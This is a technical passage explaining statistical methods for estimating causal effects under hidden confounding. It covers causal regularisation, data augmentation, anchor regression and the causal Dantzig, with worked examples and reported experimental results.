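1. Draw ℓ independent hidden sources, Z, from a standard normal distribution.
2. Mix the sources to produce the treatments, X = ZM, where M is a matrix of mixing weights.
3. Draw another list of weights, c, at random. The hidden influence on the outcome is Zc.
4. Draw the causal coefficients b at random, independently of c, and set Y = Xb + Zc.

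Janzing proves that if the weights have matching distributions, the causal coefficients b and the covariances have the same joint distribution with ℓ hidden sources as in an unconfounded sample of ℓ cases. For example, unlimited data with 50 hidden sources would be as informative about b as 50 cases without confounding. Any method that estimates b from the covariances would do equally well on both.

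Shrinkage should help because the weights are random. Suppose a causal coefficient is 1 and confounding either adds 1 or subtracts 1, with equal probability. Regression gives 2 or 0, so its squared error is always 1. Halving the coefficient gives 1 or 0, with an average squared error of 0.5. With only one treatment, confounding may happen to subtract 1, in which case shrinkage doesn't reduce the error. With many treatments in the same dataset, confounding raises some coefficients and lowers others, so the average gain is much more reliable.

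The analogy gives another explanation of why cross-validation fails. A fresh sample in the overfitting problem corresponds to fresh weights M and c in the confounding problem, which means data from a population with different confounding. Held-out cases come from the original population, so they have the same M and c as the training cases. Methods with data from several environments can use validation differently. In an example with two shifted environments, *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) found that cross-validation selected a strong penalty close to the causal solution. Its method shares a name with Janzing's but relies on the difference between the environments.

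### Estimating how much to shrink

Janzing sets the penalty with an estimate of confounding strength from Janzing and Schölkopf (2018), *Detecting non-causal artifacts in multivariate linear regression models*. Their method first replaces the treatment variables with uncorrelated combinations of them. Each combination, or direction, has a variance v. If the weights b and c have no preferred direction, the causal coefficients are about equally large in every direction. The confounding coefficients are larger where v is small, because regression divides a covariance by v.

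Suppose that both kinds of weight have a variance of 1. The expected squared coefficients in three directions are then

| Variance of the direction | Causal part | Confounding part | Share of the coefficient that ridge keeps at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 20% |

Ridge regression keeps a share v/(v + λ) of each coefficient, so it shrinks coefficients most where confounding is worst. At λ = 1, the share it keeps equals the causal part's share of the expected squared coefficient. Janzing proves that if the unknown quantities are normally distributed, ridge regression gives the most probable causal coefficients when λ is the variance of the confounding weights divided by the variance of the causal ones. In this example, this λ reduces the expected squared distance from the true coefficients from 5.25 to 1.5, compared with 3 if every coefficient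 were set to zero.

The analyst can estimate the unknown ratio of the variances from the regression coefficients. If the coefficients are concentrated in the low-variance directions, the confounding is probably strong. Janzing and Schölkopf find the most likely ratio and convert it into a confounding strength, the squared length of Γ divided by the sum of the squared lengths of b and Γ. In the three directions above, the expected squared lengths give a strength of 5.25/8.25, or about 0.64. Three coefficients would be far too few for a reliable estimate, since each is a single random draw. In simulations with 10 to 100 variables and 10,000 cases, the estimates improved slowly as the number of variables grew, and were best when the true strength was close to 0 or 1.

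Overfitting also enlarges the coefficients in low-variance directions, so the estimate can't distinguish overfitting from confounding. When Janzing and Schölkopf simulated 10 variables with no confounding, their test usually gave a false alarm with 20 cases and still gave too many with 1,000. The false-alarm rate was close to its intended level only with 10,000 cases.

Rendsburg, Vankadara and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent Estimator for Confounding Strength*, proved that the estimate generally does not converge to the true strength if the number of variables grows in proportion to the number of cases. The estimate uses the average of 1/v, which is about twice its true value when calculated from a sample with half as many variables as cases. They derived a corrected estimator that does converge. But no estimator of this type works if every direction has the same variance, because there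 are then no low-variance directions in which confounding could stand out.

The estimate also depends on the choice of units, because measuring one variable in grams instead of kilograms changes the variances of the directions. Analysts often rescale every variable to a variance of 1, but if the variables are uncorrelated, this removes all the differences in variance that the method needs. Janzing acknowledges that his own method has this problem.

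His procedure, ConCorr, is short:

1. Run an ordinary regression and calculate the squared length of its coefficients.
2. Estimate the confounding strength.
3. Multiply the squared length by one minus the strength, to estimate the squared length of the causal coefficients.
4. Increase λ until the ridge or lasso coefficients have that squared length.

For example, if the regression coefficients have a squared length of 10 and the estimated strength is 0.4, ConCorr increases λ until the squared length is 6. This assumes that b and Γ are nearly at right angles, so that their squared lengths add up to that of w.

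### When causal learning needs more shrinkage than prediction

Janzing conjectured that models meant for causal questions generally need stronger regularisation than models meant for prediction. Vankadara and colleagues proved this for one setting and showed when it fails. They defined confounding strength slightly differently, as

ζ = Γ·w / |w|²

where Γ·w is the sum of the products of corresponding coefficients and |w|² is the squared length of w. If b and Γ are at right angles, this equals Janzing and Schölkopf's measure. Otherwise ζ can be negative or exceed one. Model A has ζ = 0.5, since half of its regression slope comes from confounding. The version with a confounder coefficient of −1 has ζ = −1. If confounding is strong enough to reverse the sign of a single effect, ζ is greater than one.

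Their main theorem gives the causal risk of ridge regression as the numbers of variables and cases grow in a fixed ratio. It assumes isotropic treatments, meaning that all have a variance of 1 and none are correlated. Rearranged, the formula is

causal excess risk = excess risk for prediction + |Γ|² − 2ζ|w|²S(λ)

The excess risk for prediction is the expected squared distance from the regression function, including variance. S(λ) is the average share of the coefficients that the penalty removes, and it rises with λ. Only the last term makes the best λ differ between prediction and causal estimation. Shrinking beyond the best level for prediction lowers the causal risk if ζ is positive and raises it if ζ is negative.

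With many more cases than variables, S(λ) = λ/(1 + λ) and the excess risk for prediction is |w|²S(λ)². The causal excess risk is then

|Γ|² + |w|²(S(λ)² − 2ζS(λ))

This is lowest when S(λ) = ζ, so for 0 ≤ ζ < 1 the best penalty is λ = ζ/(1 − ζ). It is about 0.11 at ζ = 0.1, 1 at ζ = 0.5 and 9 at ζ = 0.9. (Model A's best penalty is λ = 2 because its treatment has a variance of 2.) At ζ = 1 or above, the best penalty is infinite, which sets every coefficient to zero. Learning from the observational data would then be worse than assuming the treatments have no effect.

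The best penalty for prediction can be much smaller than the best penalty for causal learning. It equals the ratio of variables to cases, divided by the signal-to-noise ratio |w|²/σ², where σ² is the variance of the outcome around the regression function. With 30 variables, 1,000 cases and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, it is 0.03. With ζ = 0.5, the best penalty for causal learning would be close to 1, more than 30 times as large.

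If ζ is sufficiently negative, the best causal penalty is zero or below. With the same 30 variables and 1,000 cases, this happens when ζ is below about −0.03. With half as many variables as cases, ζ must be −2 or lower, because shrinkage is also needed to control the variance. Vankadara and colleagues also studied models that fit every training case exactly, which sometimes predict new cases well. They proved that when ζ is positive, the linear version of such a model always has a higher causal risk than a suitably penalised one.

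Even the ideal penalty has a limited benefit. When b and Γ are at right angles and data are unlimited, the ideal ridge estimate has 1 − ζ times the squared error of plain regression and ζ times the squared error of assuming no effects. At ζ = 0.5, its squared error is half that of either alternative. At ζ = 0.1, it is only 10% lower than that of plain regression, and at ζ = 0.9, it is only 10% lower than that of assuming no effects.

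With isotropic treatments, ridge regression also shrinks every coefficient by the same proportion. If confounding makes an unimportant treatment look like the most important one, it will still look that way after shrinking. Matching the length, as ConCorr does, would shrink the coefficients too little in this setting. At ζ = 0.5, it would keep 71% of each coefficient, while the ideal is 50%.

The formula ζ/(1 − ζ) assumes isotropic treatments, but Janzing and Schölkopf's estimate of the strength ζ contains no information when treatments are isotropic. An analyst therefore could not estimate ζ that way in the setting of the theorem. Vankadara and colleagues say that their proofs can be extended to other covariances, which would be necessary for combining the formula with the estimate.

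### Are causal mechanisms independent?

The conclusion that causal learning needs more shrinkage depends on ζ being positive. The main reason to expect this is the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that the mechanisms in a system carry no information about one another. For example, knowing how the hidden causes affect the treatments should not help predict how the treatments affect the outcome.

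Vankadara and colleagues express the principle mathematically by assuming that b and Γ point in independent random directions. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, which puts ζ between 0 and 1. With d variables, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.18 with 30 variables and 0.33 with nine. The guarantee is therefore weak when there are few variables and the confounding is mild. For example, if the vector of nine confounding coefficients is a fifth as long as the vector of causal ones, ζ is negative in about three cases out of ten, and shrinkage then does harm even though the mechanisms are independent.

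Random directions are also a much stronger assumption than the principle itself. Changing a school's admissions policy need not change what employers pay for a degree, so the two mechanisms can be independent in the ordinary sense, but ability may still raise both schooling and pay, which pushes the confounding in a predictable direction. In medicine, the principle is doubtful in any form, because doctors choose treatments partly based on what they know about the effects. The assumption of random directions is more believable for large numbers of physical or biological measurements that nobody selected with the outcome in mind.

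### A bound for non-linear models

Janzing extended his argument from linear regression to arbitrary hypothesis classes. His causal generalisation bound resembles the usual guarantee that relates expected loss to training loss. With high probability, for every function in the class,

loss under intervention ≤ loss on observational data + K√((D + 1)/ℓ)

ℓ is again the number of hidden sources. D, the correlation dimension, is the number of independent patterns of covariance with those sources that functions in the class can produce. For linear functions, it is at most the number of treatment variables. K depends on how strongly the hidden sources affect the outcome and on how far functions in the class can be from the causal function.

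The hidden sources may affect the treatments in any way, but their effect on the outcome must be additive and linear, with weights that point in a random direction. A small class of functions is unlikely to contain one that matches a random combination of many sources, so the confounding behaves almost like noise. With D = 9, the square root is 0.1 for 1,000 hidden sources but 1 for 10. The bound would be of little use if ability were the only hidden source.

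An analyst can't calculate the bound, because K, D and ℓ all involve unobserved variables. Janzing expects it to provide qualitative insight rather than usable numbers. A low bound wouldn't guarantee accurate effects, since a very restricted class can already have a high loss on observational data.

### How well does causal regularisation work in practice?

Janzing's main simulation had 30 treatment variables, 1,000 cases and hidden sources that followed his model. He measured error as the squared distance from the true coefficients, divided by the sum of that squared distance and the squared length of the true coefficients. A perfect estimate scores 0 and an estimate of no effects scores 0.5. He counted a method as a success if it beat both plain regression and the estimate of no effects by at least 0.05, and as a failure if it was worse than either by 0.05. He also ran an unconfounded version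 with 50 cases, where the only problem was overfitting.

| Method | Successes, confounded | Failures, confounded | Successes, unconfounded | Failures, unconfounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConCorr, ridge | 69% | 8% | 63% | 11% |
| ConCorr, lasso | 55% | 13% | 61% | 16% |
| Cross-validated ridge | 8% | 56% | 65% | 21% |
| Cross-validated lasso | 15% | 54% | 72% | 15% |

ConCorr handled overfitting about as well as cross-validation and handled confounding far better. The advantage under confounding agrees with the theory that cross-validation shrinks coefficients too little. But the data satisfied ConCorr's assumptions, so this advantage was expected and does not show how often real confounding takes the form the method assumes.

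Janzing tested physical data from an optical device that he and Schölkopf had built. A laptop screen shows a nine-pixel webcam image, and a light sensor in front of the screen measures the brightness. A random voltage controls two small lights, one shining on the webcam and the other on the sensor, so it confounds the pixels and the measured brightness. Because the researchers recorded the voltage, they could estimate the true coefficients by including it in the regression, then leave it out and see how well a method recovered those coefficients.

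Three of the 12 datasets had no error to correct. Among the other nine, ConCorr clearly improved the estimates in three and made none worse. Earlier results from the device suggest why ConCorr did not help more often. Janzing and Schölkopf's estimates of confounding strength tended to be too low, including one of 0.77 for a purely confounded dataset, and an estimate that is too low leads to too little shrinkage.

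Janzing also used data on red wine, consisting of 11 measured properties and tasters' scores. Alcohol content had the largest coefficient, so he removed it to create confounding artificially. The error was about 0.8 with plain or cross-validated regression, 0.45 with ConCorr's ridge version and 0.35 with its lasso version. This is encouraging, but the "true" coefficients came from a regression on all 11 properties, and Janzing and Schölkopf only believed that this regression was almost unconfounded.

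A later retest by Akbar and colleagues produced much less favourable results. They applied several methods to 12 datasets of 1,000 cases each from the optical device and scored them on a scale equivalent to Janzing's.

| Method | Average error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain regression | 0.827 | 0.079 |
| Janzing's lasso method | 0.821 | 0.081 |
| Janzing's ridge method | 0.823 | 0.076 |

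The improvements are too small to matter. All three averages are well above 0.5, the score for assuming that no pixel has any effect, so shrinking the coefficients much more would have helped. Data augmentation, the main subject of Akbar and colleagues' study, reduced the error substantially, so the datasets left room for improvement.

In the retest, Akbar and colleagues used polynomials of the pixel values, mostly of degree two, whereas Janzing had used the pixel values themselves. Squares and products of pixel values do not fit his linear model with normally distributed sources, and neither does the device's single hidden confounder. But real data seldom fit that model exactly, so the retest is probably a better guide than the simulation to what an analyst should expect.

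### Shrinking in a chosen direction

Raykov, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinkage priors for Bayesian Substitute Confounders*, tested a more selective penalty. They simulated 400 cases with 80 treatments and a hidden confounder that affected 30 of the treatments. They used a factor model, which explains the correlations between treatments by a few shared hidden variables, to estimate the direction in which the confounder moved the treatments. They then penalised coefficients in that direction more heavily than the rest.

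They tuned each penalty by cross-validation on observational data and, separately, with an "oracle" that used the true causal coefficients, which is possible only in a simulation. The table gives the range of causal excess risk across four settings, which differed in how far the true effects lay along the confounded direction.

| Penalty | Tuned by | Causal excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | | about 35 |
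| Ridge | Cross-validation | about 35 |
| Directional | Cross-validation | about 35 |
| Ridge | True coefficients | 0.8 to 7.2 |
| Directional | True coefficients | 0.06 to 0.37 |

Both penalties could have removed most of the error, but cross-validation selected very little shrinkage. The confounded direction helped predict the outcome, so shrinking the coefficients along it increased the held-out loss. Knowing that direction almost exactly didn't help when the amount of shrinkage was chosen for predictive accuracy. Raykov and colleagues conclude that tuning has to target the causal error, but their successful versions do this using information no analyst would have.

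Ordinary ridge regression is poorly suited to a single confounder that moves many treatments together. Such a confounder creates a direction of high variance, and ridge shrinks high-variance directions least. To shrink the confounded direction enough, it has to shrink real effects in other directions even more, which explains why the directional penalty did so much better. In Janzing and Schölkopf's model, confounding is instead concentrated in low-variance directions, so their estimate of confounding would tend to be near zero for data with a confounder like this one.

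Raykov and colleagues also used shrinkage in the factor model itself to estimate a substitute for the hidden confounder, then adjusted for that substitute. This avoids choosing how much to shrink the treatment effects. In a simulation with 220 cases and 200 treatments, the mean squared error of the estimated effects was 0.70 without adjustment and 0.012 with adjustment for the true confounder. Two of their three shrinkage methods had errors of 0.016 and 0.017, compared with 0.24 for a factor model without shrinkage. The third method failed to find the confounder, and its error was 0.69. When the confounder influenced the treatments much more weakly, none of the methods found it.

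The substitute can only represent confounders that several treatments share. When Raykov and colleagues added a hidden variable that affected one treatment and the outcome, the error was about 1.35 even after they adjusted for the true shared confounder. Such a variable doesn't affect the correlations between treatments, so a better factor model could not have captured it.

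## Can data augmentation or data from several environments reduce confounding bias?

Both can reduce confounding bias, because each adds information that a single set of observational records lacks. Data augmentation uses knowledge that certain changes to the treatment would not affect the outcome. Data from several environments (records collected under different conditions) can show how the outcome responded when something altered the treatment.

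### Augmented data as an imitation experiment

Data augmentation means training a model on altered copies of the examples while keeping the recorded outcomes. Someone training a model to tell cats from dogs might rotate the photographs, since rotation doesn't change which animal a photograph shows. Augmentation is usually meant to prevent overfitting. Akbar and colleagues argue that it can also reduce confounding bias if it is outcome-invariant, which means that f(gx) = f(x) for every treatment x and every alteration g.

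Suppose someone intervenes to change each case's treatment from x to gx before the outcome occurs. The outcome is then f(gx) + ξ. Now suppose nobody intervenes, and the analyst changes x to gx in the records afterwards. The recorded outcome is still f(x) + ξ. If f is invariant, f(gx) = f(x), so the edited records have the same distribution as records from the real intervention. Akbar and colleagues call this intervention soft because it modifies the mechanism τ that determines the treatment rather than replacing τ entirely.

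For example, let X₁ and C be independent standard normal variables, and let

X₂ = C

Y = X₁ + 2C + N_Y

where N_Y is independent noise with variance 1. X₂ has no effect on Y, so the causal function is x₁. Regression gives X₁ the correct coefficient of 1 but gives X₂ a coefficient of 2, and the causal excess risk is 2² = 4.

An analyst who knows that X₂ has no effect can add random noise to it without violating invariance. Noise with variance 3 raises the variance of X₂ from 1 to 4 and leaves its covariance with Y at 2. The coefficient falls to 2/4 = 0.5, and the causal excess risk falls to 0.25.

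| Variance of added noise | Coefficient of X₂ | Causal excess risk | Expected loss on unaltered observational data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.25 |
| 15 | 0.125 | 0.016 | 4.52 |

As with shrinkage, ordinary held-out data would favour the worst choice, which here is to add no noise.

The analyst could do even better by leaving X₂ out of the model, which has the same effect as adding infinite noise. Augmentation is more useful when every variable is relevant. For instance, every pixel of a photograph may matter for recognising a cat, even though the photograph's angle doesn't.

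Akbar and colleagues prove that, in a linear model with normally distributed variables and unlimited data, outcome-invariant noise never raises the causal excess risk above that of plain regression. They state that it lowers the risk if and only if the noise moves the treatments along "spurious features", directions in which the treatments are correlated with ξ. They advise analysts to use such augmentation generously, since at worst it acts as ordinary regularisation.

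### Does augmentation change the data or the estimator?

Akbar and colleagues say that their method reduces confounding bias because it manipulates the data. But there is another way to describe what happens. If G is noise with mean zero and covariance Σ_G, independent of everything else, the expected loss of a linear predictor h on the augmented data is

E[(Y − hᵀ(X + G))²] = E[(Y − hᵀX)²] + hᵀΣ_G h

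Training on infinitely many noisy copies is therefore the same as training on the original data with the penalty hᵀΣ_G h. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, derive this for noise that is independent across variables and note that measurement-error researchers have long known it. In the example, the penalty is 3h₂², a ridge penalty on X₂ alone.

How the total error splits into confounding bias and statistical bias depends on whether the augmented or the original dataset is used as the reference. In the augmented data, the confounding bias is −0.5x₂ and there is no statistical bias. In the original data, the confounding bias is still −2x₂, and the penalty adds a statistical bias of 1.5x₂. The predictor and the total error are the same either way, so Akbar and colleagues' description is legitimate, but it does not separate augmentation from shrinkage.

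The improvement comes from knowing which direction to penalise. Ordinary ridge regression also shrinks the correct coefficient of X₁, and even with the best penalty, λ = 4, its causal excess risk is 0.8. Penalising only X₂ reduces this risk to 0.25 at a strength of 3, and the risk approaches zero as the strength grows.

The penalty also implies that the condition for improvement must be corrected when treatments are correlated with each other. Suppose that X₁ = C + N_X and X₂ = C, and that neither affects the outcome, Y = 2C + N_Y. Regression gives coefficients of 0 and 2. Adding noise to X₁ changes nothing, because its coefficient is already zero, even though X₁ is correlated with ξ. The noise helps only if it penalises the confounding coefficients Γ, so Σ_G Γ must be nonzero. For isotropic treatments, this is the same as Akbar and colleagues' condition.

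Data augmentation can lower the causal excess risk while making the estimate of an individual effect worse. Let X₁ = C + N_X again, but now let X₁ affect the outcome, so that Y = X₁ + 2C + N_Y. Regression on X₁ and X₂ gives X₁ the correct coefficient of 1, because X₂ records the confounder C exactly. Adding noise with variance 3 to X₂ makes it a poor record of C. The causal excess risk then falls from 4 to about 2.04, but the coefficient of X₁ rises to about 1.86.

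### Instrument-like regression

In the augmented data, the noise G resembles an instrument because it changes the treatment and is independent of the confounder. But an ordinary instrument must also be informative about the outcome, which outcome-invariant noise is not. In the example with X₂ = C and an independent X₁, using G as an instrument would show that the coefficient of X₂ is zero but would not determine the coefficient of X₁.

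Akbar and colleagues therefore propose "IV-like" regression, which minimises

instrumental loss + α × ordinary loss

The instrumental loss, E[(Y − E[h(X) | G])²], is the mean squared difference between the outcome Y and the average prediction h(X) at each value of G. The ordinary loss determines the parts of h that the instrumental loss leaves undetermined.

For a linear model with additive noise, this amounts to stronger augmentation. The penalty becomes (1 + 1/α) hᵀΣ_G h, so setting α = 1 has the same effect as doubling the noise variance. In the example, setting α = 1 lowers the coefficient of X₂ from 0.5 to 2/7 (about 0.29). Akbar and colleagues describe the method as a worst-case application of the augmentation and prove that its causal excess risk is never higher than that of augmentation alone.

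### How well does augmentation work in experiments?

Akbar and colleagues kept each augmented dataset the same size as the original, so larger samples can't explain any improvement. Their main simulation had 32 treatment variables and 2,048 cases, and they added noise in all 31 directions that did not affect the outcome. Plain regression's error grew as they increased the confounding. Augmentation reduced this error, and instrument-like regression reduced it further. Using the noise as an ordinary instrument gave unstable and generally poor estimates.

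In theory, an α close to zero is best with unlimited data, but intermediate values worked best in these finite samples. The results were similar when the simulation included each direction with a probability of only two-thirds. Akbar and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed the directions from the true coefficients. An analyst who knows all 31 directions has only the size and sign of the effect along one remaining direction left to learn, and most analysts know far less than that in advance.

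They also used the 12 optical-device datasets on which Janzing's shrinkage methods had barely helped. The scale is the same as before, so estimating every effect as zero scores 0.5. The ranges in the table cover three ways of choosing α.

| Augmentation | Average error, augmentation alone | Average error, instrument-like regression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.827 | |
| Random noise | 0.707 | 0.639 to 0.662 |
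| Rotations and flips | 0.617 | 0.619 to 0.623 |
| Random permutations of the pixels | 0.513 | 0.527 to 0.540 |
| All of these | 0.513 | 0.509 to 0.574 |

Permuting the pixels produced a large reduction, from 0.827 to 0.513. The invariance is plausible, because the measured brightness should depend little on how the nine pixels are arranged. In a model linear in the pixels, unlimited permutations make all nine coefficients equal, so the model reduces to a regression on total brightness.

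Even so, an average of 0.513 is no better than the score for assuming that the image has no effect on the sensor. Augmentation removed much of the harm from confounding but did not produce a useful estimate of the effects. Instrument-like regression helped noticeably only with random noise, and even that improvement was unclear because the standard errors were around 0.08 or 0.09.

The random noise was also not outcome-invariant, since making a pixel brighter should change what the sensor measures. The noise's covariance was a tenth of the pixels' covariance, so in a model linear in the pixels it multiplies every coefficient by 10/11. This shrinkage uses no knowledge of the device. Most of the fitted models also included squares and products of pixel values, and the noise may have had a larger effect on those terms.

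Akbar and colleagues fitted polynomials of the same degree as the true function to avoid statistical bias from misspecification. This makes the experiment a cleaner test of confounding, but an analyst with a new device would not know the right degree. For both the simulation and the optical device, they measured error by the plain squared distance between coefficients, for which their theorem gives no guarantee. In the example where X₁ = C + N_X affects the outcome, suppose that X₂ records 4C instead of C. Plain regression gives coefficients of 1 and 0.5, a squared distance of 0.25 from the truth. Adding very strong noise to X₂ gives 2 and 0, which raises the squared distance to 1.

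Their third experiment used coloured images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. A digit's colour agreed with its label 80% or 90% of the time in the training data, but only 10% of the time in the test data. A model that learned only the shapes could be right 75% of the time in both training and test, while one that learned only the colours would do better in training but be right only 10% of the time in the test.

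Akbar and colleagues trained a small neural network, using slight changes to hue, brightness, contrast, saturation and position as augmentation. Augmentation substantially improved on ordinary training, and instrument-like regression with a cross-validated α had the best result of any method. These results are encouraging for non-linear models, to which the theorems do not apply. But the test's designers knew that colour was the misleading feature, and changing the hue or saturation obscures that feature.

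### Anchor regression

Instead of inventing changes to the treatment, an analyst may have records of real ones. Anchor regression uses an observed variable from outside the system, called an anchor, that makes the data vary. It might be a batch number, a location or a time period. Rothenhäusler and colleagues' example is the same as Model A, the earlier model with a hidden confounder, except that an anchor A, equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, also affects the treatment:

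X = A + C + N_X

Y = X + 2C + N_Y

The method splits each prediction error into the part that the anchor predicts and the remainder, and weights the square of the first part by γ. Its objective is the same as that of instrument-like regression, with γ = 1 + 1/α. In the example, the slope is (4 + γ)/(2 + γ). It is 2 at γ = 0, which corresponds to adjusting for the anchor, and about 1.67 at γ = 1, which is ordinary regression. As γ grows, the slope approaches the instrumental-variable estimate of 1.

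Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the objective equals the largest expected loss over a set of shifts, whose size depends on γ. In the example, the set contains every shift that replaces A with a constant whose square is at most γ.

| Method | Slope | Loss with no shift | Loss with a shift of 1.8 | Loss with a shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting for the anchor | 2 | 3 | 6.24 | 28 |
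| Ordinary regression | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.3 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| Instrumental variable | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The causal slope has the same loss whatever the size of the shift, but it is not the best choice for a shift of 1.8. For someone who expects moderate changes and only needs forecasts, γ = 5 is a better choice, although its slope overestimates the effect by 29%. Only the training data need to include the anchor. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) points out that the anchor is typically missing from the data on which the model will be used.

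Estimating the causal effect requires a very large γ and an anchor that is a valid instrument. If the anchor also affects the outcome or the hidden confounder directly, the estimate generally does not approach the causal effect. The guarantee about forecasts still holds for shifts like those the anchor produced, which then include changes to the outcome or the confounder.

### Estimating an effect from the difference between environments

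*Causal Dantzig* (Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2017) shows how to recover causal coefficients in a linear model from two datasets collected in different environments, even if the analyst doesn't know exactly what changed between them. The difference must come from additive changes to the treatments that are uncorrelated with the noise and the hidden confounders and don't affect the outcome directly.

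Suppose environment 1 follows Model A, without an anchor. In environment 2, an unrecorded source adds independent variation with variance 3 to the treatment. Unlike augmentation, this changes the actual treatment, so the outcome responds to it.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of X² | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Average of XY | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Regression slope | 2 | 1.4 | |

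Dividing the difference in the average of XY between the two environments by the difference in the average of X² gives 3/3 = 1, the true effect. The regression slope is wrong in both environments, and pooling the data in equal proportions gives 11/7, or about 1.57. The division works because the average of XY equals the average of X² plus the average of Xξ. The average of Xξ is 2 in both environments, so subtraction removes it. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call this equality across environments inner-product invariance.

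Data from the second environment also distinguishes Model A from the unconfounded Model B. In Model B, the same change to the treatment would raise the average of XY from 4 to 10, and the estimate would be 6/3 = 2, the true effect in that model.

An earlier method, invariant causal prediction, looks for a set of variables such that the outcome's distribution conditional on them is the same in every environment. It would fail here, because hidden confounding makes the slope 2 in one environment and 1.4 in the other. It also has to test every subset of the variables, which becomes impractical with more than about 20 variables. The causal Dantzig requires only one calculation, and it tolerates errors in measuring the treatments if those errors have the same distribution in each environment.

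The method's accuracy depends heavily on why the environments differ. Suppose that, in environment 2, the confounder's variance doubles and nothing else changes. The average of X² rises from 2 to 3 and the average of XY from 4 to 7, so the estimate is 3, further from the truth than ordinary regression. With two environments and one treatment, the data can't reveal this error because a single ratio always fits perfectly, so the analyst has to know something about why the environments differ.

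### Causal regularisation with two environments

The causal Dantzig divides one difference between environments by another, so its estimates are unstable when the environments are similar. Kania and Wit (2022), in a paper titled *Causal Regularization* like Janzing's, therefore proposed a range of estimators between pooled regression and the causal Dantzig. They minimize the sum of the losses in two environments plus a penalty on the difference between those losses. Their method requires a linear system, one environment with no shift, and one with a shift in the treatments.

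*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* generalises this to any two environments in which the squares and products of the variables have finite averages. Both environments may have shifts, and the true relationships can be non-linear, but the predictor is still a weighted sum of the treatments or of functions of them. Let R₁(h) and R₂(h) be the expected losses of a predictor h in the two environments, and R₊(h) their sum. Let Δ_XX be the difference between the environments in the average of XXᵀ, and Δ_XY the difference in the average of XY. The causal Dantzig solution h* satisfies Δ_XX h* = Δ_XY.

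One treatment may vary more in environment 1 while another varies more in environment 2. The difference R₁(h) − R₂(h) then has no minimum, so it can't serve as a penalty. The generalised method replaces each eigenvalue of Δ_XX with its absolute value to give a new matrix |Δ_XX|, and defines the penalty

R_Δ⁺(h) = (h − h*)ᵀ |Δ_XX| (h − h*)

This is never negative, and it is zero at h*. The worst-case loss is then

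largest loss over the set C_γ = ½R₊(h) + (γ/2)R_Δ⁺(h)

C_γ contains every distribution in which the averages of squares and products stay within a limit. The limit is the mean of those averages in the two observed environments plus γ/2 times the difference between them, with its eigenvalues made positive in the same way. The formula follows almost directly from this definition, so the guarantee's usefulness depends on how realistic the set is. A future environment that differs in some other way may lie outside the set.

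The predictor that minimises the worst-case loss has a closed form. In the example with one treatment, it is

(11 + 3γ) / (7 + 3γ)

The estimated slope equals the pooled slope of 1.57 at γ = 0, falls to 1.4 at γ = 1 and 1.11 at γ = 10, and approaches the causal effect of 1 as γ grows.

The limit is not always causal. The theorem lists three conditions under which it is:

- The mean outcome, given its direct causes, is a linear function that is the same in every environment.
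- Inner-product invariance holds for all the treatments, including those that do not affect the outcome.
- Δ_XX is invertible, so the environments differ enough to determine every coefficient.

The condition on the mean outcome would rule out most hidden confounding. In the example, the mean outcome given X is 2x in environment 1 and 1.4x in environment 2, and neither is the causal function. The estimate still approaches 1, because the proof uses only inner-product invariance and the invertibility of Δ_XX. The method can therefore remove confounding bias in cases that the theorem, as stated, excludes.

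*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* also includes a simulation in which the estimates do not converge to the causal coefficients. One variable causes the outcome, with a coefficient of 1, and the other is an effect of the outcome, so its causal coefficient is 0. The second environment shifts both variables and the outcome itself. The estimates approach 0.44 and −0.92, respectively. They are good for stable forecasts under similar shifts but would mislead anyone who used them to choose an intervention.

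Cross-validation chooses γ by minimising R_Δ⁺, rather than the ordinary predictive loss, on held-out data. It therefore pulls the estimate towards h* whether or not h* is causal.

Anchor regression can use a label for the environment as its anchor, but the label contains less information than the full comparison. With two environments, using the label only forces the average prediction errors to be equal, and this single restriction cannot determine two coefficients. In the example with one treatment, the label would not help, because X and Y average zero in both environments.

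### Applications to cells and a light tunnel

*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* tests the method on gene activity measured in single human retinal cells, using the activity of nine genes to predict that of a tenth. One training environment had 11,485 cells with no targeted intervention, and the other had 1,120 cells in which researchers had intervened on one of four predictor genes. The test data came from 417 other interventions.

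With all the training cells, cross-validation selected γ = 1.93, and ordinary regression had the lower error in about 75% of the test environments, mostly by small margins. With only 100 cells from each training environment, cross-validation selected γ = 0.28, and ordinary regression had the lower error in only 23%. The method also reduced some of the largest errors. Its advantage appeared mainly with the smaller sample, which suggests lower variance more than less confounding bias. The experiment measured only predictive error, so it can't show whether the estimated gene effects were closer to the truth.

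The other application used a light tunnel, a laboratory device with adjustable lights, polarisers and sensors, whose causal structure is known. The outcome was the infrared light at one sensor. Five of the 17 measured variables affect it directly: three colour settings of the main light and the brightness of two small LEDs. The data came from 53 environments with 1,000 observations each, which gave 1,378 pairs of environments. For each pair, the analysis fitted a flexible curve for every variable and tested at the 5% level whether the variable mattered.

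Cross-validation chose a positive γ for 857 pairs. The averages for those pairs were

| | Ordinary regression | Causal regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct causes detected | 64.7% | 63.7% |
| Other variables correctly rejected | 64.1% | 68.1% |
| Share of detected variables that were direct causes | 44.0% | 47.5% |

Causal regularisation wrongly flagged about 3.8 of the 12 other variables, compared with 4.3 for ordinary regression. The reported p-value of about 10⁻¹² overstates the certainty of this difference because its calculation treats the pairs as independent, although they reuse the same 53 environments. The improvement was small partly because the sensor reading does not affect any other variable in the device, so ordinary regression was unlikely to mistake an effect of the outcome for one of its causes.

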